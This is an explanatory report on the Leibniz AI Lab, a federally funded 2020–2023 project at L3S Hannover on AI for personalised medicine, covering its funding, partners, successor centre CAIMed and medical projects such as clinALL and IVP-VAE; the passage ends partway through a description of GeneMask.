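# The Leibniz AI Lab at the L3S Research Center in Hannover: its international partners, medical projects and work on trustworthy AI

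## What was the Leibniz AI Lab, and why was it set up?

The Leibniz AI Lab (Leibniz KI-Labor) was a research project on artificial intelligence for medicine in Hannover, Germany. It ran from 1 May 2020 to 31 December 2023, according to *Leibniz AI Lab*, the project's archive entry at L3S, the research centre that hosted it. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) funded it with a grant of about five million euros. Computer scientists in Hannover, colleagues from Hannover Medical School (MHH) and visiting professors from other continents were to develop AI for personalised medicine, which bases diagnosis and treatment on the individual patient's features, such as genes, history and living conditions. L3S first announced the project as the Leibniz-Zukunftslabor ("Leibniz Future Laboratory"), and the ministry writes its name as LeibnizAILab.

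Patients with the same illness can react very differently to the same treatment, and some get severe side effects and no benefit. To predict how each patient will react, a doctor has to weigh a great many facts about them. BMBF's *Bespoke AI medicine* presents this as an opportunity for AI, because machine learning can search patient data on a scale that no doctor can. The ministry hoped AI would speed up drug development and improve diagnosis and treatment.

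The lab's host, the L3S Research Center, is older and much larger. It started in 2001 as the Learning Lab Lower Saxony, and Leibniz University Hannover and the Technical University of Braunschweig run it jointly. Its researchers first worked on learning and on access to information over the web, then moved into machine learning as data and computing power grew. L3S's *Excellent Research Made in Lower Saxony* gives a staff of around 200 researchers in computer science, law, philosophy and sociology, and lists medicine, production, mobility, science and education as the main fields of application. L3S (2023) reported an annual budget of 15.5 million euros in June 2023, of which only 2 million was basic funding. The lab's five million euros over three years comes to about 1.7 million a year, or roughly a tenth of L3S's annual budget.

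Despite its name, the Leibniz AI Lab was a fixed-term project rather than a permanent institute. L3S, which is presumably funded mostly through such projects, now lists it as completed.

### The competition of 2019

The money came from a competition called "International Future Labs for Artificial Intelligence", which the BMBF opened in March 2019. BMBF's *International Future Labs for Artificial Intelligence* gives its aims as stronger research cooperation across borders and more visibility for Germany as a place for research and innovation. When Anja Karliczek, then research minister, announced the awards, she said of the first aim, "Insights of international significance require international cooperation" (quoted in the German Aerospace Center's *Artificial intelligence in earth observation* (2020)). The second aim had a commercial side. A note on the competition in L3S's magazine, *Binaire*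 (2020), refers to making "KI Made in Germany" an internationally recognised brand.

*Förderinfo vom 05.04.2019*, a research funding newsletter (Hagen, 2019), describes the funding terms. Universities, research institutes and companies in Germany could apply until 21 June 2019. A winner could receive up to five million euros, including overheads, for up to 36 months. It had to assemble a team of nine to twelve scientists, about two thirds of them established researchers from abroad. The team had to include people from at least two partner countries, and the ministry preferred countries outside Europe.

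The ministry was strictest about physical presence. Every scientist had to spend at least 18 months at the lab, and the stays had to overlap so that the whole team worked in one place for at least nine months. The BMBF would fund only physical facilities in Germany and expressly excluded virtual networks. Eighteen months away is difficult for a professor with a chair and a research group on another continent. The ministry may not have enforced that minimum, since the winning lab in Berlin announced that its foreign guests would each stay for at least one year.

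Hagen also lists the ministry's measures of success for the Future Labs, which were temporary by design: publications, patents, new products or services, and partnerships that would outlive the grant.

Hannover chose the medical focus itself. The ministry listed technical fields, including automated proof, knowledge-based systems, pattern recognition with machine learning, robotics, and interaction between people and machines, and let applicants decide where to apply them. Medicine made sense for L3S because it already counted personalised medicine among its four main areas of application and had a medical school in the same city to work with.

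An independent jury picked three winners from 14 proposals, in which more than 35 German and more than 70 foreign institutions had taken part, according to TU Berlin (2020). Each of the three could expect up to five million euros over three years:

- **Munich: Earth observation.** The Technical University of Munich (TUM) led AI4EO, together with the German Aerospace Center. Its researchers set out to analyse satellite data in order to model the growth of cities, the world's food supply and natural hazards. TUM's *German government awards 5 million Euros to support artificial intelligence research* gives a planned team of 27 researchers from 20 organisations in nine countries.
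- **Berlin: automated biology laboratories.** The Technical University of Berlin led KIWI-biolab. Its aim was a robotic laboratory that plans and improves its own experiments with microorganisms, for use in making medicines and sustainable plastics.
- **Hannover: personalised medicine.** Leibniz University Hannover coordinated the Leibniz AI Lab.

Hannover differed from the other labs in working with patient records. These are among the most sensitive kinds of data, and a wrong answer can harm the patient. Hannover shared its concern for ethics with the other labs. The full title of the Munich lab ends in "Reasoning, Uncertainties, Ethics and Beyond", and its researchers planned to study the misuse of satellite data and the protection of privacy.

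### Three years on paper, 44 months in fact

The lab began work in 2020, following a 2019 competition. L3S announced its success in the first magazine issue of 2020, funding began on 1 May, and the researchers held their first workshop over three days in August.

The lab started on 1 May 2020, and the call allowed no more than 36 months. That period would have ended on 30 April 2023, but the lab continued for another eight months. L3S gives the actual dates in its archive entry, but directly below them it still has the original announcement that the researchers "will spend three years" on the work.

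Neither L3S nor the ministry explains why the lab ran longer. The most likely reason is the coronavirus pandemic. According to BMBF, the foreign researchers had to postpone their arrival in Hannover, and the team moved every meeting online, including the opening workshop. The central condition of the competition was that the ministry would not fund virtual networks, but the Leibniz AI Lab was more or less a virtual network for its first months. More time would have been a natural way to make up for this. The Munich lab also overran. TUM's *International AI4EO Future Lab* gives that lab's running time as 2020 to 2024, which suggests a common cause rather than a delay specific to Hannover. The figure of about five million euros dates from 2020, before the lab's run was extended.

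### The five project leaders

Hannover Medical School's *Leibniz AI Lab* lists the five Hannover professors who led the project and their institutions. Wolfgang Nejdl, the executive director of L3S and a professor at Leibniz University, headed the lab and researches web search and data mining. Bodo Rosenhahn, also of L3S and Leibniz University, works on the automatic interpretation of images. Sören Auer directs the TIB, the national library of science and technology in Hannover, and works on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts and the relations between them.

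The other two came from the medical side. Michael Marschollek belonged to the Peter L. Reichertz Institute for Medical Informatics. Thomas Illig of MHH heads the Hannover Unified Biobank, which supplied the lab with data. Eight professors from abroad were to join these five, making the international share slightly less than the two thirds the ministry had asked for.

### "Intelligent, reliable and responsible"

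L3S said the lab would develop "intelligent, reliable and responsible" systems. It already used this phrase for its AI research in general, according to the magazine article that introduced the lab. The lab was to apply this existing research programme to medicine and bring in people from abroad to work on it.

L3S's *Future Lab* (2020) lists what belongs to the programme but defines none of the terms, so a made-up example may help. A doctor uses software to estimate whether a certain drug will help a woman with breast cancer. The lab did have a project on the success of breast cancer treatment.

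**Intelligent** covered the technical methods. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, here the records of earlier patients, to find patterns that predict who responds to the drug. A knowledge graph could store what researchers already know, for instance that a certain gene variant changes how the body breaks the drug down. Software that extracts information from the web could add findings from new publications. Sensor fusion combines measurements from several instruments, and scene interpretation identifies what an image shows. Probabilistic methods estimate how uncertain the result is, so that the doctor sees "between 50 and 80 per cent" instead of a simple yes. L3S called combining the statistical methods with the explicit knowledge in the graphs one of the most promising directions in AI research at the time.

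**Reliable** covered reproducibility and robustness. A method is reproducible if another team that runs it on the same records gets the same result. It is robust if its estimate stays sound when the input is somewhat flawed, such as when a blood value is missing, someone has mistyped the woman's age, or her records come from a hospital that measures things differently. Such faults are common in medical data, and L3S wrote in 2020 that AI needed strategies for data that are wrong, missing or skewed.

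L3S placed privacy by design alongside these two, meaning that developers build data protection into a system from the start. In the example, the programmers who train the model never learn the woman's name. Part of this protection was organisational rather than built into software. According to L3S's article *Research for Trustworthy Precision Medicine*, written in early 2023 or shortly before, the biobank compiled the anonymised data sets and controlled their release. It isn't obvious which adjective privacy belongs to. L3S mentioned it together with robustness in 2020, but its current statement of principles puts it under "responsible".

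**Responsible** covered results that are "explainable, fair and attributable". A system is explainable if a user can learn, in meaningful terms, why it gave its output. The doctor should be able to see, for example, that the low estimate for this patient rests mainly on two gene variants and an earlier treatment, so that she can check whether the reasoning makes medical sense. L3S also wanted understandable decisions because it saw them as a way to satisfy the European data protection regulation.

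A system is fair if it does not disadvantage people because of traits such as sex or origin. If few immigrants appear in the old records, the program may be less accurate for immigrant patients. This concern was relevant to the lab's own work. L3S's *Global cooperation on the road to personalised medicine* reported that the lab's breast cancer researchers wanted to know whether education and migration background are connected with the success of treatment.

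Fairness is also harder to define than the other terms, because it has several formal definitions that can conflict. If the drug helps 60 of every 100 women in one group and 40 of every 100 in another, a program that predicted perfectly would recommend it to exactly those women. It would then fail a definition that requires recommending the drug to equal shares of both groups. A program that met that definition would have to be wrong about some of the women. Someone has to decide which definition matters in each case, because more computing power can't resolve the conflict.

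"Attributable" means that if the program gives a bad estimate and the patient is harmed, it should be possible to say whether the manufacturer, the developers or the clinic is responsible.

Together, these demands are usually called trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is explainable, fair, robust, protective of privacy and accountable. L3S did not use the phrase in its 2020 announcement of the lab, but the later article has a section under that heading. The section refers to the ethical guidelines of an expert group appointed by the European Commission, and the draft European AI law drew on those guidelines. Nejdl's description of the programme in that article is almost word for word the one from 2020, so the terminology had changed more than the programme.

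The lab's organisers also wanted it to become one of the central points of contact in Germany for AI in personalised medicine. They needed medical problems to work on but had not settled on a list at the outset. Hannover Medical School (MHH) wrote in an early notice that the lab was still looking for projects that would benefit from AI, and that several proposals had already come in from MHH and the Fraunhofer Institute for Toxicology and Experimental Medicine.

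## Who took part, how did they work together, and what continued after 2023?

According to the L3S archive entry, the eight professors from abroad were to come from Melbourne, Perth and Sydney in Australia; Wellington in New Zealand; Kharagpur in India; Stanford in California; and two institutions in Singapore, Nanyang Technological University and the Advanced Digital Sciences Center. Presumably one was to come from each. L3S also mentions European partner institutes but does not name them.

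According to the magazine article that introduced the lab, 20 doctoral students were to join them, while L3S advertised 12 positions for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Both figures could be right if the grant paid for the 12 posts and the 20 included students with other funding. One copy of the advertisement went to researchers in information science, with a note on which research areas would suit them, so the lab was recruiting beyond computer science.

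In 2020, three of the foreign professors explained in the L3S magazine why they wanted to take part. David Suter of the University of Adelaide had just won three years of funding for software that detects calcium deposits in the abdominal aorta. He said such projects were slow to expand because his laboratory lacked staff and money and it was hard to judge which new ideas would work. A large collaboration could help with both problems. (Adelaide is not on L3S's list of partner cities, and neither the list nor the magazine gives a reason.) Timos Sellis of Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne wanted international partners and a way to make his institute's results known in Europe.

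Niloy Ganguly of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur thought the members could use the wide differences between their countries' health systems to develop solutions that would work under many cultural and economic conditions. The lab does not seem to have been set up to do this. Its medical problems came from MHH, and the published accounts describe the foreign members as contributing expertise, without mentioning patients or hospitals in their own countries.

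### Working online

Megha Khosla, a senior researcher at L3S, coordinated the lab when the pandemic forced it to start online. She told BMBF that it took a while to find a time for the first workshop that suited everyone. When it is nine in the evening in Hannover in August, it is noon in Stanford, half past midnight in Kharagpur and seven the next morning in Wellington.

The lab chose its medical projects from several use cases that MHH staff presented at the August 2020 workshop. "Use cases" was the lab's term for medical problems on which computer scientists and physicians would work together. In January 2021 the participants met again online to develop the selected use cases. They formed a team for each one, and regular seminars followed.

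On 10 and 11 June 2021 the lab held a larger online workshop, "Harnessing Big Data for Precision Medicine and Healthcare". More than 100 people from around the world took part, and L3S put the talks on YouTube. L3S calls this the lab's first workshop, but BMBF describes two earlier ones. The June workshop was probably the first open to outsiders.

L3S later fitted its meeting rooms with large touch-screen computers for video calls, so that people in Hannover could meet colleagues abroad at any time. Khosla said the lab had made "huge progress" and that its way of working had become more modern and flexible, though she was its coordinator and was speaking to her own funder, so she was unlikely to be critical. Video calls did allow professors who could not leave home for long to attend seminars, and part of the collaboration could stay online after travel resumed.

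### The staff

The team grew gradually. According to a BMBF page written or updated after March 2022, it had 33 people: 20 professors, four postdoctoral researchers and nine doctoral students. The plan in L3S's magazine was also for 33 people, but with 13 professors and 20 doctoral students. The 12 advertised posts were closer than the plan to the actual number of junior researchers, which was 13.

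BMBF does not name the 20 professors. The five project leaders and eight foreign partners account for 13, and some of the other seven were probably physicians from MHH who worked on the use cases. Professors who run a clinic or research group can usually give such a project only a small part of their time, so the 13 younger researchers probably did most of the daily work.

Khosla ran the lab through its online start and handed it over to Cameron Pierson and Zhao Ren in March 2022. BMBF gives no reason for the change.

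### The visiting professors

L3S named five visiting professors in early 2023, the lab's last year. Boneß (2023) interviewed three of them in *A conversation with visiting professors*, and an L3S notice of 3 February, *Neue Gastprofessoren am Leibniz AI Lab* (2023), introduced the other two.

| Visiting professor | Home institution | Field | Time in Hannover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niloy Ganguly | Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur | Deep learning and network methods for accurate and fair predictions | There in early 2023 |
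| Prasenjit Mitra | Pennsylvania State University | Data mining, predictive and causal models, medical informatics | There in early 2023 |
| Manolis Koubarakis | National and Kapodistrian University of Athens | Knowledge graphs for data about place and time | Left shortly before the interview appeared |
| Elisabeth Hildt | Illinois Institute of Technology | Bioethics, neuroethics, ethics of AI | From January 2023 |
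| Grigoris Antoniou | University of Huddersfield | AI methods for medicine, especially mental illness | From January 2023 |

Of these five visitors, only Ganguly was among the professors L3S had presented in 2020. Six of the eight places on the original list were in Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, but none of the five came from those countries. Two came from the United States, though neither from Stanford, and two came from Greece and Britain, countries L3S had not named in 2020.

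The two articles do not mention Suter, Sellis or anyone from Singapore or Stanford. Some of them may have visited, because Boneß writes that several professors had been guests since the lab began and names only three. After March 2022, BMBF still listed Singapore, Australia and New Zealand as countries whose researchers were "working at" the lab, but so much of the work was online that this did not require a stay in Hannover.

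Hildt and Antoniou could not have met the ministry's 18-month minimum. They arrived in January 2023, less than 12 months before the lab closed, and L3S expected them to stay for "the next few months". Either the ministry had relaxed its rule or it did not count such guests as part of the core team. Shorter stays would also help explain why the group changed so much, since a professor can arrange a few months away more easily than a year and a half.

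The visitors told Boneß they had both professional and personal reasons for coming. Ganguly liked the idea of using AI for precision medicine and wanted to work with researchers from all over the world. Mitra, who had already worked on AI in medicine, mentioned the lab's resources and the quality of MHH as a university hospital, but he also wanted to live in Europe, and his daughter was studying in Germany. Koubarakis had worked long before with Wolfgang Nejdl, the head of the lab, on peer-to-peer systems (networks in which computers exchange data directly). He had followed L3S's research since then and applied for a visiting professorship when he heard about the lab.

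Koubarakis's account shows that the lab took applications from outside the original partnership, and that Nejdl's older contacts helped to fill places. Koubarakis's group had spent more than a decade on AI and remote sensing, which is closer to the subject of the Munich Future Lab than to medicine. But he also worked on knowledge graphs, which were part of the Hannover lab's programme from the start. Antoniou and Hildt matched the lab's needs more directly. Antoniou had worked with Britain's National Health Service on AI for mental illness, and psychiatric disorders were one of the lab's use cases. Hildt brought expertise in ethics, which the lab needed for its work on assessing medical AI.

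All three interviewees praised the friendly atmosphere at L3S. Boneß handled the lab's communications, so the interview was partly publicity and is weak evidence of how well the collaboration worked.

### Ties with the visitors after 2023

Antoniou seems to have kept a formal connection to Hannover. AI Grid, a network for AI researchers, describes him as a computer scientist at Huddersfield and a visiting professor at L3S. He is the network's ambassador in Great Britain, and its profile page, *Prof. Dr. Grigoris Antoniou*, lists him as a professor at both Huddersfield and Leibniz University Hannover.

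Neither page is dated, so the descriptions may date from his stay in 2023. Even a current title would not show that he still does research with people in Hannover. The pages are slight evidence of one lasting tie, with someone who joined in the lab's final year from a country outside the original plan.

### CAIMed

Much more continued within Lower Saxony, the German state whose capital is Hannover. On 15 November 2023, six weeks before the lab closed, the University of Göttingen (2023) announced CAIMed, a new research centre for AI and causal methods in medicine, with Nejdl as its spokesman. Causal methods are used to find out what brings about a disease or a recovery, while ordinary machine learning mostly finds things that tend to occur together.

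The new centre is larger than the lab and is funded for longer. It has about 15 million euros in funding over five years, according to the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research (HZI) announcement *New Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and causal methods in Medicine*. That is about three million a year, compared with roughly 1.7 million for the lab as originally planned, though more institutions share the centre's funding. The money comes from a joint programme of the state's science ministry and the Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder, whereas the federal government funded the lab.

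L3S gives the term of the Lower Saxony Center for AI and Causal Methods in Medicine as 1 November 2023 to 31 October 2028, so the centre overlapped with the lab by two months. L3S lists six partners: Leibniz University Hannover, MHH, the Technical University of Braunschweig, the Helmholtz Centre, the University of Göttingen's data science institute and Göttingen's university hospital.

None of these announcements mentions the Leibniz AI Lab or calls CAIMed its successor. The same is true of MHH's *Constitutive Supervisory Board meeting of the Lower Saxony Centre for AI* and L3S's *Kick-off for CAIMed*, which reports the official launch in Göttingen on 6 May, presumably in 2024. Officially, then, CAIMed is a new centre. One possible reason for the omission is that the state and the foundation were presenting their own centre and had little reason to advertise an earlier federal project.

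The people involved suggest a closer relationship. MHH reports that the supervisory board appointed Nejdl chairman of CAIMed's board of directors and Michael Marschollek a member. Both had been among the lab's five project leaders. Boneß, who had interviewed the lab's visitors, became CAIMed's communications and project manager. The Hannover Unified Biobank, which had supplied the lab with data, also works with the centre. MHH's *AI meets comprehensive patient data* (2025) reports that Maximilian Schieck of the biobank was among those who presented research to the state's science minister in September 2025. His poster was about FedCov, a project to predict long COVID from the data of several German patient studies.

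CAIMed has a group for trustworthy AI and causality, subjects the lab's researchers had also worked on. It also has an ethics group in Göttingen, with L3S as a partner, which started later than the centre itself. UMG's *Lower Saxony Center for AI and Causal Methods in Medicine (CAIMed)* gives the group's term as January 2025 to October 2028 and its grant as 551,434 euros.

Both programmes cover cancer and paediatric intensive care. The lab had a use case on recognising organ failure in children in intensive care, and CAIMed's researchers showed the minister a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the same kind of ward. L3S's *AI for the Medicine of Tomorrow*, which describes the visit, does not say whether the model developed from the lab's work. It says the model gives early information about risks and reduces hospital staff's workload, but provides no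 figures.

Psychiatry, the lab's other large topic, is less prominent. CAIMed's home page (2023), last updated in November 2026, lists four medical "missions": infectious diseases, cancer, cardiovascular diseases and sensory perception.

The international partnership did not carry over in the same way. All six CAIMed partners are in Lower Saxony. The lab was built around visiting professors, whereas CAIMed has 13 research groups, at least two of which its founders planned as junior groups led by early-career researchers. The head of the Volkswagen Foundation said the centre could attract talent from all over the world, but its purpose is to connect hospitals and computer scientists within one region. This may be more useful to Hannover's physicians and computer scientists than a changing group of guests, but it does much less for the cross-border cooperation that the federal ministry funded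 the lab to promote.

CAIMed is still active, with almost two years of funding left. In March 2026 its researchers met in Hannover to discuss how to evaluate software that supports clinical decisions, as AI Grid's *Scientific Exchange on Medical AI* reports. The next meeting is due in Göttingen on 10 December 2026. According to CAIMed's *MeetUp December 2026* (2026), it will cover the regulatory steps to clinical approval, the possible misuse of generative AI and the role of AI boards in hospitals, with a speaker from the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices.

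## What did the medical projects do, and what did they produce?

In 2021 the lab had three medical projects, on breast cancer, psychiatric diseases and childhood leukaemia. By early 2023 L3S listed five. It had added Covid-19 and paediatric intensive care, and had replaced psychiatric diseases with neurodegenerative ones such as Parkinson's, a change for which it gives no reason. The psychiatric project had appeared to be the largest. In 2021, according to L3S, its researchers were examining genetic information from around 50,000 patients with schizophrenia to look for subtypes of the disease. In 2023 L3S mentioned schizophrenia only as a condition that some Parkinson's patients also have.

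### Waiting for patient data

The researchers started without most of the records they needed. In BMBF's *LeibnizAILab develops an AI solution for breast cancer*, Megha Khosla called the supply of data one of the lab's biggest problems. The team went through long application processes at MHH and the Michael J. Fox Foundation for Parkinson's Research. The lab still lacked some of the data at least 22 months after it started, in March 2022 or later.

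A patient's laboratory values, treatments and genetic tests may come from different institutions and years. Staff at the Hannover Unified Biobank merged these records, prepared them for machine learning and advised on which patients to include. The biobank also controlled the release of the data. Its head, Thomas Illig, helped lead the lab, so the delays presumably came from the approval procedures rather than from reluctance to share.

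The other difficulty was small samples. A neural network can have hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, so if it is trained on only a few hundred patients, it can fit their peculiarities instead of learning patterns that apply to other patients.

### Breast cancer

Some women with breast cancer receive neoadjuvant therapy, meaning treatment before surgery to shrink the tumour. Doctors count it as successful if they find no tumour cells afterwards in tissue from the breast and lymph nodes. The lab's researchers wanted to predict which patients would reach this result, to help doctors choose whether to start with drugs or surgery.

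According to BMBF, the project has data on 5,000 patients, including their tumours, treatment, survival, genes, family history and social circumstances. L3S's *AI identifies factors for therapeutic success* (2023) reports that after cleaning the data, the team had 260 patients with 16 relevant variables each. Neither source explains the difference. Presumably many of the 5,000 never had neoadjuvant therapy, and others had incomplete records. L3S reports no finding on education or migration background.

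The team used decision trees and other classifiers to predict the outcome, with about 75 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the 260 women had a successful result. If a quarter did, a program that predicted failure for everyone would also be right 75 per cent of the time.

The team also put the data into a knowledge graph, expecting it to improve the predictions. BMBF wrote that the graph could be used to answer questions like "Which form of treatment is best for Patient X?" Predicting success after drug treatment isn't enough to answer that, because doctors had medical reasons for giving those women drugs first, and the women may differ from those who went straight to surgery. L3S reported in 2023 that the team was working on the causal relationships, but gave no results.

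### Childhood leukaemia

The leukaemia project got furthest. In acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, immature white blood cells multiply and crowd out healthy blood cells. Doctors sort children with the disease into genetic subgroups to help decide how intensive their treatment should be. About 30 per cent of patients did not fit any subgroup, according to L3S's *AI improves diagnosis and treatment* (2023).

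*An artificial intelligence-assisted clinical framework to facilitate diagnostics and translational discovery* (Tang, Antić and colleagues, 2024) describes clinALL, the tool the project produced. The researchers had data on 1,365 patients with a median age of five, most of them from a large treatment study. Laboratories had already measured the activity of cancer genes in these patients' cells, using a test that covers 1,385 genes. clinALL turns each patient's profile into a point on a flat map, with similar profiles close together. Doctors can display other facts on the map, such as drug response or relapse.

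Two classifiers also suggest a subgroup for each patient: linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, and a neural network whose connections follow known biological pathways. Tang and colleagues measured both with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when a classifier misses members of a subgroup or puts the wrong patients in it.

| Test data | Linear discriminant analysis | Neural network |
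|---|---|---|
| The team's own patients, held back from training | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| Targeted sequencing data from another study | 0.924 | 0.915 |
| Whole-transcriptome data from another study | 0.889 | 0.864 |

The scores on outside patients better indicate how the tool would do in another hospital. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to subgroups missing from the outside data. When they retrained the classifiers on only the seven subgroups in the third data set, both scored above 0.95. The old statistical method did slightly better than the neural network on all three sets.

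Routine tests had left 447 of the 1,365 patients without a subgroup, and clinALL suggested one for 347 of them (78 per cent). Some of these suggestions may be wrong, because the classifiers can choose only among the ten subgroups in their training data. Any suggestion for a child who belongs to none of them is only the nearest match.

The cases the team checked in the laboratory are stronger evidence. Four undetermined patients lay next to one with a known rearrangement of the gene KMT2A, and all four turned out to have a KMT2A rearrangement that routine tests had missed. Two other patients seemed to have extra chromosomes but lay close to patients with too few. Further analysis showed that they belonged in the group with too few, which has a poor prognosis and needs intensive treatment. Such an error could lead doctors to treat a child too mildly.

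A finding about relapse is much less certain. Seven of the ten relapses in one subgroup lay close together on the map, which might help doctors recognise children at risk when they are first diagnosed. But ten relapses are very few, and the researchers noticed the cluster by looking at the map afterwards.

Tang and colleagues write that clinALL "is integrated into routine diagnostics", the clearest report of clinical use for anything the lab made. They did not measure whether it changed treatment or improved survival. Hannover Medical School's *AI tool improves diagnosis of leukaemia in children* credits the work to the lab's leukaemia project and says clinALL will "revolutionise" diagnosis and treatment, which goes well beyond this evidence. The tool's modest role is consistent with the 2026 review *Molecular Pathology, Artificial Intelligence, and New Technologies in Hematologic Diagnostics*,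 which describes AI in this field as a tool for scaling and integration "rather than an autonomous diagnostic system".

### Parkinson's disease and Covid-19

People with Parkinson's disease vary widely in their symptoms and response to treatment. Doctors mostly define subtypes by problems with movement, although depression or poor sleep often comes first. The lab's researchers wanted to find subtypes using genetic data and both kinds of symptoms, starting with young patients and those who also had schizophrenia or severe depression. L3S's *More than just a tremor* (2023) describes these aims but gives no results. *Data-driven Patient Subtyping for Parkinson's Disease*, a page by the project's doctoral student, Soumyadeep Roy, describes a method based on decision trees. It reports that the subtypes also appeared in an independent group of patients, but gives no figures and cites no paper.

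The Covid-19 project aimed to find out why some people barely notice the infection while others die of it. The biobank had collected samples since the start of the pandemic, and its researchers decoded patients' DNA, focusing particularly on those who had needed ventilation. The raw molecular and clinical data came to more than 14 terabytes, according to L3S's *Fighting the pandemic with data analysis* (2023). Data scientists from L3S and the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research were to search the data for early signs of how the disease would develop. Here too, L3S described the plan and the data but reported no findings.

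The lab's public software list has no entry for Parkinson's, Covid-19 or breast cancer. Results may still have appeared elsewhere, for example in the final reports that ministry-funded projects normally have to file with the TIB library in Hannover.

### Intensive care and the IVP-VAE model

The intensive-care project was meant to warn doctors when a child's organs were about to fail. MHH provided anonymised records of more than 3,500 patients. Many AI models assume equal intervals between measurements, but a monitor measures heart rate continuously, while doctors order blood tests only when they need them. Zhao Ren, the lab's co-coordinator, said in L3S's *Helping doctors make decisions* (2023) that the team had solved this problem with a model based on neural ordinary differential equations. The researchers first trained the model on a large set of health records, then refined it for tasks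 such as predicting death or length of stay.

*IVP-VAE* (Xiao, Basso and colleagues, 2023) describes what is probably the same model or a closely related one. The model uses the same mathematics on the same kind of data and also predicts death, and Leonie Basso is both an author of the paper and a contact for the L3S article. But Xiao and colleagues did not predict length of stay or organ failure, and they used no records from Hannover.

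The first half of the name stands for "initial value problem", which consists of a rule for how fast a quantity z changes, dz/dt = f(t, z), and the value of z at one moment. Together these determine z at every other moment, earlier or later.

Suppose the amount of a drug in a patient's blood halves every four hours. A laboratory measures 42 units four hours after admission, 19 units after eight hours and 5 units after 16 hours. The method then works like this:

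1. **Go back to admission.** Doubling 42 once gives 84. Doubling 19 twice gives 76, and doubling 5 four times gives 80. None of these calculations needs the result of another, so a computer can do all three at once.
2. **Combine the estimates.** Their average is 80.
3. **Go forward again.** From 80 units at admission, the rule gives 40, 20 and 5 units at the three times. These are close to the real measurements, and training adjusts the model to make the differences small.
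4. **Forecast.** The same rule gives 2.5 units after 20 hours.

In the real model, a neural network learns the rule from thousands of records. The patient's state is 20 numbers instead of one. Another network first converts each set of measurements into such a state, using a marker for each missing value. Each estimate of the starting state is a probability distribution, and the model draws a starting state from a mixture of these distributions. To predict death, the model weights all the estimates equally and passes the starting state to a small classifier.

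The second half of the name, "variational autoencoder", refers to a model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the record into a summary, here the starting state, and the decoder tries to rebuild the record from it. In the example, step 1 belongs to the encoder and step 3 to the decoder, and both use the same rule in opposite directions. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dz/dt = 1 − 2tz. Solving it backwards from z = 0.32 at t = 2 gives z = 1 at t = 0, and solving it forwards from there gives 0.32 again. The encoder and decoder can therefore share one solver, which leaves fewer numbers to learn from the data.

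The model's direct predecessors, Latent-ODE and Latent-Flow, process a record in order, carrying the state forward to each measurement and correcting it there. Records in the largest test set had 173 time points on average, so each one took a long chain of steps that a computer could not run in parallel.

Xiao and colleagues tested the model on three public collections of intensive-care records, mostly from adults. It used the first 24 hours of each stay to forecast measurements for the next 24 and to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The table compares its faster version, IVP-VAE-Flow, with the best of eight earlier models on each task. The score for deaths is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the forecast error, lower is better.

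| Data set | Stays | Missing values | Deaths: IVP-VAE | Deaths: best rival | Forecast error: IVP-VAE | Forecast error: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 26,070 | 98% | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0.727 | 0.715 |
| PhysioNet 2012 | 3,989 | 84% | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.567 | 0.584 |
| eICU | 12,312 | 65% | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.581 | 0.578 |

The model was about as accurate as the best alternatives, with differences no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Its main advantage over its predecessors was speed. Training to predict deaths in MIMIC-IV took about 50 hours for Latent-Flow and a little over four for IVP-VAE-Flow, based on the time per training round multiplied by the number of rounds.

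In another test, more relevant to Hannover, Xiao and colleagues cut the MIMIC-IV data to between 250 and 4,000 records for training and validation, and report that their model beat all the others at every size. MHH's 3,500 children fall within this range. But normal values vary a lot between newborns and teenagers, so success with adult records does not guarantee success with children.

ELISE, a decision-support system for the same hospital's paediatric intensive care, was separate from the lab's work, although Michael Marschollek, one of the lab's leaders, co-wrote several ELISE papers. The federal health ministry funded it from October 2020 to December 2023, according to the University of Münster's *A learning and interoperable, smart clinical decision support system*. ELISE's researchers published a data set from the unit and a series of papers on detecting sepsis and organ failure, which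 do not count as the lab's output. The university says only that ELISE's models "may be integrated" into routine care once they are accurate enough, and L3S described the lab's own system as still in development.

### MicroRNAs and gene sequences

Two other medical papers on the lab's software list avoided the wait for hospital records by using public data.

MicroRNAs are short molecules that regulate genes, and changes in them can contribute to disease. Testing every possible link in a laboratory would be slow and expensive. *A message passing framework with multiple data integration for miRNA-disease association prediction* (Dong, Schrader and colleagues, 2022) presents MPM, a program that suggests which links to test first. It looks for genes that connect a microRNA with a disease. Databases of these connections have gaps, so MPM first fills some in by passing information between genes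 that interact. It then keeps the 100 genes, out of more than 23,000, that best distinguish types of disease, and a classifier estimates the probability of each link.

Dong and colleagues compared MPM with six earlier methods on 21 independent test sets, most of them for diseases absent from the training data, and reported that MPM did best on 20. Its largest gain on the three biggest sets was 11.5 per cent, from 0.435 to 0.485 in average precision, which measures how highly a method ranks true links. An earlier program by some of the same researchers did better than MPM on ordinary cross-validation.

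MPM's results for individual diseases were mixed. It ranked three of the ten microRNAs known to be linked to Down syndrome in its top four out of 1,618, but ranked another 1,576th. For a form of leukaemia, eight of its top ten suggestions were among 310 microRNAs associated with patients' survival. However, none of the seven microRNAs known to be linked to that leukaemia were among the 310, so survival may not be a good check on the predictions. Dong and colleagues put predictions for 3,679 diseases on a public website. The predictions are suggestions for laboratory work and can't be used to diagnose a patient.

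*GeneMask* (Roy, Wallat and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for training language models on DNA. Such models learn by filling in hidden parts of a sequence. DNA has no words, so researchers usually hide short stretches at random, and many of these are too easy to guess. If GATTCG is very common, a model that sees GAT can guess TCG without learning much. GeneMask picks random positions and scores the six-letter stretches around each one by how often their letters occur together, compared with what the frequencies of their parts would predict. It selects the highest-scoring stretch at each position, then hides the whole stretch at the half of the positions with the highest scores and single letters at the rest.

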